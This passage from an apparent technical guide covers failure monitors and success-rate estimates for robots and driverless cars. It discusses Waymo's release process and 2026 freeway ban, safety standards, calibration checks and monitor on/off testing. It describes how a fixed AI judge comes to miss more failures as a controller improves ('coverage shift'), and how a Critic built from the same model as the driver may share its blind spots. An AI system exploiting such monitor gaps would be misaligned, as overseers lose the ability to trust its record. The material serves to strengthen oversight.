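gap = v_r t + ½at² + (v_r + at)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and t is the rear vehicle's response time. In the worst case, the rear vehicle accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at only b, while the front vehicle brakes at B. If both travel at 20 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least about 40 metres. If the gap is smaller, the rear vehicle has to brake. Like the parcel robot's recovery check, this calculation needs no past outcomes but can't allow for objects that the car hasn't detected.

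### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA offers carmakers a software platform called DRIVE AV, which contains two driving systems. One is an end-to-end AI model, and the other is a safety-certified system for perception and planning. The platform debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a Level 2 system, so a person must supervise it and take over if it fails.

On its product page, NVIDIA doesn't explain what the certified system checks or which plan the car follows when the two systems disagree. If the certified system can overrule the AI model, the car has a monitor like those in the previous section. If the car instead picks the plan with the better score, its safety also depends on the scoring. The page doesn't mention estimating the chance of success from past cases.

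### The operational design domain

A company can also limit risk by deciding in advance where and when its cars may drive. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that an automated driving system is designed for. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of draft United Nations rules by the law firm Sidley, lists what a manufacturer must include in its description of the ODD: geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic.

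An ODD works like a table of success rates with only two entries, "good enough" inside the domain and "not good enough" outside it. The building's manager could exclude narrow, dim doors from the delivery robot's domain. The robot would then succeed at about 97% of the doors it tried, and it would only have to recognize which doors to avoid. But the porter would have to take the parcel through every narrow, dim door, including the 60% that the robot could have managed.

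In California, a company needs permission to widen its ODD. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expansion that included San Diego and Sacramento on November 21, 2025. The company may use less than its permit allows. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that before November 2026, Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas.

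Conditions can change faster than permits do. In April, the California DMV announced new rules that let emergency officials order a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The company has two minutes to comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This protects people at a fire or a crash even if the cars would not have recognized the danger, but only if an official sends the order.

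### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo uses its performance record most directly when it decides whether to release new software. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that the company applies. Some of them concern procedures, such as whether engineers have resolved known bugs. Others compare the car's predicted or observed performance with a benchmark:

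| Criterion | Measure | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Adjusted rate for human drivers |
| Collision avoidance | Results in conflicts that other road users start | Reference model of driver behavior |
| Rules of the road | Events per mile or success rate per encounter | Waymo's targets |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowdowns and strandings | Waymo's targets |

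The collision prediction combines collisions and near-collisions from real driving with simulations of what could have happened. One reference model Waymo uses for collision avoidance represents an unimpaired driver watching the conflict. Impeded progress includes many of the events that count as task failures here, such as strandings.

A success rate per encounter with school buses, for example, is similar to the regional success rates described earlier. Favarò and colleagues don't publish Waymo's numerical targets and argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure.

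The evidence comes from tests of the new software and from earlier versions whose behavior is still relevant. Waymo doesn't combine the results into one number because it considers a fully quantitative total impossible at present. The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as a narrower operational design domain (ODD), a gradual rollout or a limit on the fleet's total mileage.

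A mileage limit is useful when the failure rate is uncertain. Suppose engineers are confident that new software will cause no more than one injury crash per million miles. If the company limits the fleet to 200,000 miles, the expected number of injury crashes is at most 0.2. The company can then check the record before it allows more miles.

Waymo also chooses how to divide the miles between cities. Rain of a certain intensity may be within the ODD everywhere but much more common in one city, which raises the uncertainty there. The delivery robot has the same problem when it moves to a hospital where narrow doors are more common.

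Waymo uses a model it calls the Critic to find problems in its driving logs. The company says the Critic examines the millions of miles that its cars travel each week, as well as tens of billions in simulation, and leaves the most complex cases to engineers. It also says that without a strong Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If all three misread a scene in the same way, the error may never enter the record.

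### Construction closures on freeways

In November 2026, California restricted Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) because of failures in a specific condition. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide to "evaluate our performance", in the company's words (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

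According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), Waymo cars had already driven into active construction zones on May 18, which led to restrictions and corrective actions. The company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June (Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*, 2026) and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The DMV based the November order on the cars' repeated entry into zones where construction workers and equipment were present.

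Waymo says that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They therefore don't affect its crash statistics, which show 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But a car that drives into an active work zone has broken a safety limit, so a performance record should count it as a harmful failure even if nobody gets hurt.

A separate failure rate for each driving condition could have shown the problem much more clearly than a fleet average. Suppose a fleet makes a million freeway trips, encounters 500 closures and enters five of them. It fails on one trip in 200,000, but at one closure in 100. KQED and Sataua report Waymo's incidents but not how many closures its cars handled correctly, so their figures aren't enough to calculate a rate. The three cars near Burlingame entered the same closure, so they provide less evidence than three independent cases would.

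The May incidents were enough to show that closures needed their own estimate. After Waymo changed the software, the old failure rate no longer applied directly, so the company needed new outcomes. If the new version had passed 40 closures without entering one, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still have been 7%. To bring the bound below 1%, Waymo would have needed 299 independent closures without an entry. Simulations and closed tracks could provide many of these, but only if the simulated closures were as difficult as real ones.

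Whether such an estimate could have stopped the cars depends on why they entered, which the reports don't explain. If they recognized the closure but planned a bad path, a monitor could have looked up the high failure rate at closures and triggered a fallback. If they mistook the closure for open road, a monitor that relied on the same perception would have looked up the failure rate for open road instead. A list of planned closures from the highway agency could have helped in both cases if it was accurate and up to date.

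The ban on freeway driving is a coarse fallback because it prevents both entries into freeway closures and every freeway trip that would have gone well. A narrower rule, such as avoiding stretches with planned roadworks, would allow more trips but require knowing where the roadworks are. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

### What standards and regulations require

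Several standards and regulations deal with the safety of automated driving:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | First published in 2020 | A safety case for the whole system |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Acceptably low risk from hazards that arise without a fault |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Safety arguments for AI components |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted in June 2026; countries decide how to apply it | Safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use |
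| UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections until late January 2027 | Similar requirements, as part of vehicle approval |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600 calls for developers to track indicators that would show if a claim in the safety case was wrong. For example, if a company claims that its cars recognize construction closures, each entry into a closure counts against that claim.

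ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur even when every part works as designed, such as when a camera system misinterprets an unusual scene. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains how engineers turn a general idea of acceptable risk into a test. They choose a benchmark, such as human drivers or an established system, and use it to set an acceptance criterion, the highest risk they will accept. They then choose test methods and translate the criterion into validation targets that the system can meet or miss.

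Suppose the acceptance criterion is one wrongful entry per 10,000 closures. By the rule of three, validating this at 95% confidence requires about 30,000 independent closures without a wrongful entry. A different test method would need a different validation target, but the acceptance criterion would stay the same.

A system can meet its target for overall risk and still be unsafe in one situation. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore separates "global" criteria, which apply to total performance, from criteria for individual scenarios. It also requires enough confidence that unforeseen scenarios won't break the limits.

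The two UN regulations came from the same process. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in use, report on their performance and equip them to store safety data. The regulations rely more on these processes than on pass-or-fail tests, as a Japanese delegate explained in a session summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft that Sidley analyzed set no numerical performance limits and didn't require any particular technology, so a manufacturer could use a record-based monitor as evidence in its safety case but wouldn't have to.

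The regulations require a fallback. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that some systems may hand control to a person. If that person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, called a mitigated risk condition. Other systems must work without a person to take over. In September 2026, a British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs still raised questions about how to define this condition and what the vehicle must do after reaching it.

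UN News expected the new rules to take effect within about a month of their adoption on June 24, 2026, but Regulation No. 185 is taking longer. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period. Regulation No. 26 does not apply in the United States unless the government adopts it through its own procedures.

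Older European rules also use human driving as the benchmark. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) compares the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving with an earlier UN regulation on automated lane-keeping. Unlike the UN regulation, the EU one ties its risk criteria to the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. Human crash rates differ between kinds of road, so a system that drives only on freeways should have to match people's record on freeways, not their average over all roads.

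Regulators are still working out which measurements to collect. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUROC of 0.832. These measurements can reveal a problem sooner than crashes do, but they may miss failures such as driving through an empty part of a work zone.

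The American road safety agency, NHTSA, is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving. Possible chapters include safety cases, monitoring after deployment and driving in work zones. The agency is accepting comments until July 31, 2027.

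## Checking that the estimates and the monitor work

Engineers can check the estimates against recorded outcomes, but to check the monitor they must also find out what would have happened without it. Both checks need new runs that were not used to build the record, train a predictor or choose a threshold.

### Calibration by condition

Suppose a driverless car's monitor gives each of 1,000 new runs either a 95% or an 80% chance of success:

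| Stated chance | Successes by day | Successes at night | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 490 of 500 (98%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 570 of 600 (95%) |
| 80% | 264 of 300 (88%) | 56 of 100 (56%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

Overall calibration is perfect, but at night the stated chances average 87.5% and the car succeeds in only 68% of runs. The daytime estimates are too low by just enough to cancel this error in the overall figures. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) notes that good calibration across a whole population need not hold in any particular subgroup. Engineers therefore have to compare stated chances with success rates separately for every condition that matters, including conditions not used to compute the estimate.

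Small groups also show gaps by chance. If the true success rate is 90%, the observed rate in n independent runs has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), which is 6 percentage points for 25 runs and 2 points for 225. A 10-point shortfall could easily be chance in the smaller group but not in the larger one. Among 20 conditions, about one will show a gap of at least two standard deviations even if every estimate is right.

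Calibration can also change during an attempt. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the calibration error of OpenVLA's action confidence fell sharply over the first half of an attempt, then levelled off or rose again. Averaging the confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score as the attempt went on, but generally made calibration worse. Failing attempts had lower averages, but not nearly low enough. Near the end, almost all the attempts with the lowest averages failed, even though those averages were still high.

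### Splitting the Brier score

To calculate the three parts of the Brier score, engineers group the runs by stated chance. Let w_k be the share of runs in group k, p_k their stated chance, q_k their actual success rate and ȳ the success rate of all runs. The average squared gap within a group is (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that adding up the groups gives

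Brier score = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − sum of w_k(q_k − ȳ)² + sum of w_k(p_k − q_k)².

The three terms are base uncertainty, resolution and unreliability. (The last two are the discrimination and miscalibration of the earlier formula.) For the car, ȳ is 0.89:

| Estimate | Base uncertainty | Resolution | Unreliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 89% | 0.0979 | 0 | 0 | 0.0979 |
| 95% or 80%, as above | 0.0979 | 0.0054 | 0 | 0.0925 |
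| Separate rates for day and night | 0.0979 | 0.0158 | 0 | 0.0821 |
| 95% or 80%, night runs only | 0.2176 | 0.0144 | 0.0401 | 0.2433 |

Always stating the average success rate gives perfect calibration but no resolution. The monitor's estimates do slightly better. Their error at night doesn't show up as unreliability over all runs, because the daytime error cancels it, but it lowers resolution. Estimating success rates separately for day and night runs would almost triple the resolution.

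*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its unreliability. The monitor meets this standard over all runs but not for night runs, where always predicting the night average of 68% would give a better Brier score (0.2176 against 0.2433).

### Comparison with cheap rivals

An estimate should outperform three baselines. The weakest is the constant average. The controller's own confidence, after Platt scaling on the same outcomes, is stronger. The strongest is often a small model that uses a few observable variables, such as door width, light level, task name and elapsed time. In the audit by Advani and colleagues, for example, the driving command alone predicted many heading errors.

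Li and colleagues tested how much camera images improve predictions of a robot arm's failures. They trained one predictor on the arm's state and actions and another that also used images. They then froze both and tested them on 1,248 new simulated episodes of two tasks. The images raised the AUROC by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 the team had set in advance as a worthwhile gain. On one of the two tasks, the images made the predictions worse.

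They also found that a published failure monitor scored higher because its settings had been chosen on the test runs. When they chose the settings on half of those runs and scored the monitor on the other half, its early-detection score fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on one task.

### Holding out whole places

Splitting data by drive can still leave near-copies of a scene in both the training and test data if several drives pass the same spot. In NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, 89.6% of the test samples lie within four metres of a training sample, according to *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026). *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that all the networks it examined, which draw a map of the road from camera images, did significantly worse when the training and test areas didn't overlap. They had apparently learned to recognize places and reproduce the maps they had seen there.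 A failure predictor could similarly learn which doors in one building are difficult without learning what makes a door difficult.

Which records to hold out depends on how the machine will be used. The Oxford car was meant to repeat one route, so holding out whole drives was a fair test. If a delivery robot is about to move to a hospital, engineers should hold out whole buildings. If a car is about to go through its first winter, they should hold out all the drives in snow. With records from only five buildings, they can hold out each in turn, but five results give only a rough estimate of the error in a sixth building.

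Alarm thresholds need the same test. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, set the thresholds of several robot-arm monitors to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new runs, a monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped moving gave false alarms in about 7%. A predictor similar to SAFE, tested on tasks outside its training data, gave them in 26.5%.

### Tests with the monitor on and off

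A monitor can detect errors well and still make the machine less useful, or even less safe. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose three measures for the whole system:

- **Safety gain:** the harm that the monitor prevents, minus any harm it causes.
- **Residual hazard:** the harm that remains with the monitor on.
- **Availability cost:** the useful work lost because of the monitor.

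In a simulator, engineers can measure all three by replaying the same scenarios with and without the monitor, as Ferreira and colleagues describe in their survey. Guerin and colleagues did this for a car in 53 simulated drives. In each drive, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and most drives also had an image fault such as smoke or sun flare. Without the monitor, about 15% of the drives ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but cut the time the car spent driving by 80%.

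The same monitor looked much better when the team scored it on individual images. By that measure, it removed three quarters of the hazard and reduced availability by only 6.5%. The loss of availability differs so much between the two measures partly because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive. A car that could set off again would lose less time.

Needless alarms can also be dangerous. In another test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. If the monitor rejected every site, the drone would open a parachute wherever it was. Rejecting a good site could therefore send the drone somewhere worse. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by the sites it rejected, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would have landed. Guerin and colleagues stress that such results apply only to the model and conditions tested.

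Engineers should separately count the harm caused by stopping. Suppose the delivery robot has 12 collisions in 1,000 attempts without a monitor and six with one. If two of those six happened because someone walked into the stopped robot, the monitor prevented eight collisions and caused two. A better failure predictor might prevent some of the other four, but preventing the two caused by stopping would require a different way of stopping.

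Stopping a robot can waste more than it saves, even when the stop does no harm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated whether it was worth stopping a simulated robot arm after an alarm and restarting the task, counting a reset as equivalent to ten typical successful runs. The monitor that detected a lack of movement caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Each failure it caught saved the equivalent of 0.09 resets, while each false alarm wasted 1.24, so one false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 detected failures. The monitor needed a false-alarm rate of at most 1% to break even, but its rate was 7%.

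Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the usual measures of detection and timing were favorable in 61 of 75 comparisons. In none of the 15 was acting on the alarms shown to reduce losses compared with ignoring them. But every failure in these tests was a run that reached its time limit, and the calculation of losses did not include damage. Monitors can be far more valuable where failures cause damage or injury. They also did better when failures were common. One monitor reduced losses with a weakened controller that failed in 34% of runs.

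The number of failed runs that could have been saved also depends on the fallback. For one controller, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a moment from which continuing would probably have succeeded. With a scripted recovery movement, in which the arm paused, released any object and pulled back, the number rose to 33. For a weakened version of the same controller, the script lowered the number from 50 to 43 of 51 failed runs.

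Nobody can replay a physical attempt exactly, so engineers can alternate between days with the monitor on and days with it off, with a person standing by. They can also run the monitor silently, so that it records alarms without acting on them. This measures missed failures and false alarms, but not the harm caused by stopping.

### How the monitor changes its own record

Even without an update to the controller, the record can become misleading after release, because the monitor affects which outcomes enter it.

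Suppose the delivery robot's monitor would catch 40 of every 50 failures. Once it starts stopping the robot, those 40 attempts no longer produce outcomes, and the only failures in the log are the 10 that the monitor missed. If engineers retrain the failure predictor on this log, it will underestimate how often the robot fails at narrow, dim doors. The robot may then try those doors again, and the failures will return.

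To prevent this, the robot can ignore one in ten alarms, chosen at random, while a porter stands beside it. Each of those outcomes then counts ten times in the record, to represent itself and the nine attempts that the monitor stopped. Where a failure could injure someone, these trials should be run in a simulator or on a closed track.

### Better controllers and harder failures

Improving a controller can also change which failures remain. In October 2026, Guan, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, using a simulated robot arm that had to put a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged each attempt from a single image from a low camera in front of the tray. The judge, its instructions and the camera stayed the same throughout.

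The controller was a script with adjustable settings, such as the height at which it released the cube. In each round, the team ran 100 attempts and refitted the settings to the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. They did not use the judge's verdicts in this training. For comparison, they also ran one version with unchanged settings and another with settings refitted to all attempts. They repeated the experiment 20 times, which gave 10,000 attempts per version over the five rounds they analyzed.

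They concentrated on "hovers", failures in which the gripper still holds the cube above the floor of the tray:

| Measure | No training | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Attempts ending in a hover that the judge accepted | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
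| Share of hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Training made undetected hovers much rarer, but the share of remaining hovers that the judge missed rose by 18.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1). This is probably because more of the remaining hovers were below the rim, which hid the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Guan and colleagues call this change in the failures that reach a fixed judge "coverage shift".

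More than half of the increase also appeared when the team refitted the settings to all attempts, which didn't improve the success rate. Better performance therefore explains only part of the shift. The script used the same height settings whether or not it released the cube, so learning to release lower probably lowered the hovers too. A neural network might not behave this way. The result comes from one judge, one task and one camera position, and the trained controller produced only 175 hovers.

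Even so, it shows why a judge's old error rate can be misleading. The judge rejected 89 of those 175 hovers. An engineer who knew only that it used to miss 31% of hovers would estimate a total of about 129, a quarter too few. A fixed test set such as FailBench can't reveal this problem, because it contains the failures of earlier controllers. People have to check a fresh sample of the current controller's attempts, including some that the judge accepted.

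A second camera can help if it shows what the first one misses. From directly above, the judge accepted none of the 160 hovers below the rim, but from an oblique angle it accepted all of them.

### When to rebuild the record

Several changes in use suggest that the record is out of date:

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| False alarms are more frequent than the threshold should allow | New tasks or surroundings |
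| More states have few similar cases in the record | New operating conditions |
| People take over more often, but the estimates stay the same | A cause of failure that the estimate ignores |
| People disagree with the automatic judge more often | Coverage shift |

After a change to the controller, its sensors or the fallback, engineers should stop using the old outcomes until a retest supports keeping them. A few successful retests can rule out a large drop in performance, but not a small one.

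Between updates, they can compare predicted and actual failures in each condition every month, using outcomes that people have checked. If each of the latest 200 independent attempts had a stated failure chance of 5%, about ten should have failed. Seventeen or more would fail by luck only about 2% of the time, so seventeen failures is a reasonable threshold for rebuilding that condition's record. If the true failure rate had doubled to 10%, this rule would detect the change in about four months out of five.

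With 20 conditions, the same rule would give a false signal about every two months. Raising the limit to 20 failures would make false signals rare, but the rule would then have only about a 50% chance of detecting a doubled failure rate in any one month.

Harmful failures need a stricter rule, because even hundreds of attempts without one give only a loose upper confidence bound on how often they happen. If the robot collides at a kind of door where the estimated collision rate was close to zero, the porter should take over at those doors until engineers have found the cause and collected new outcomes.
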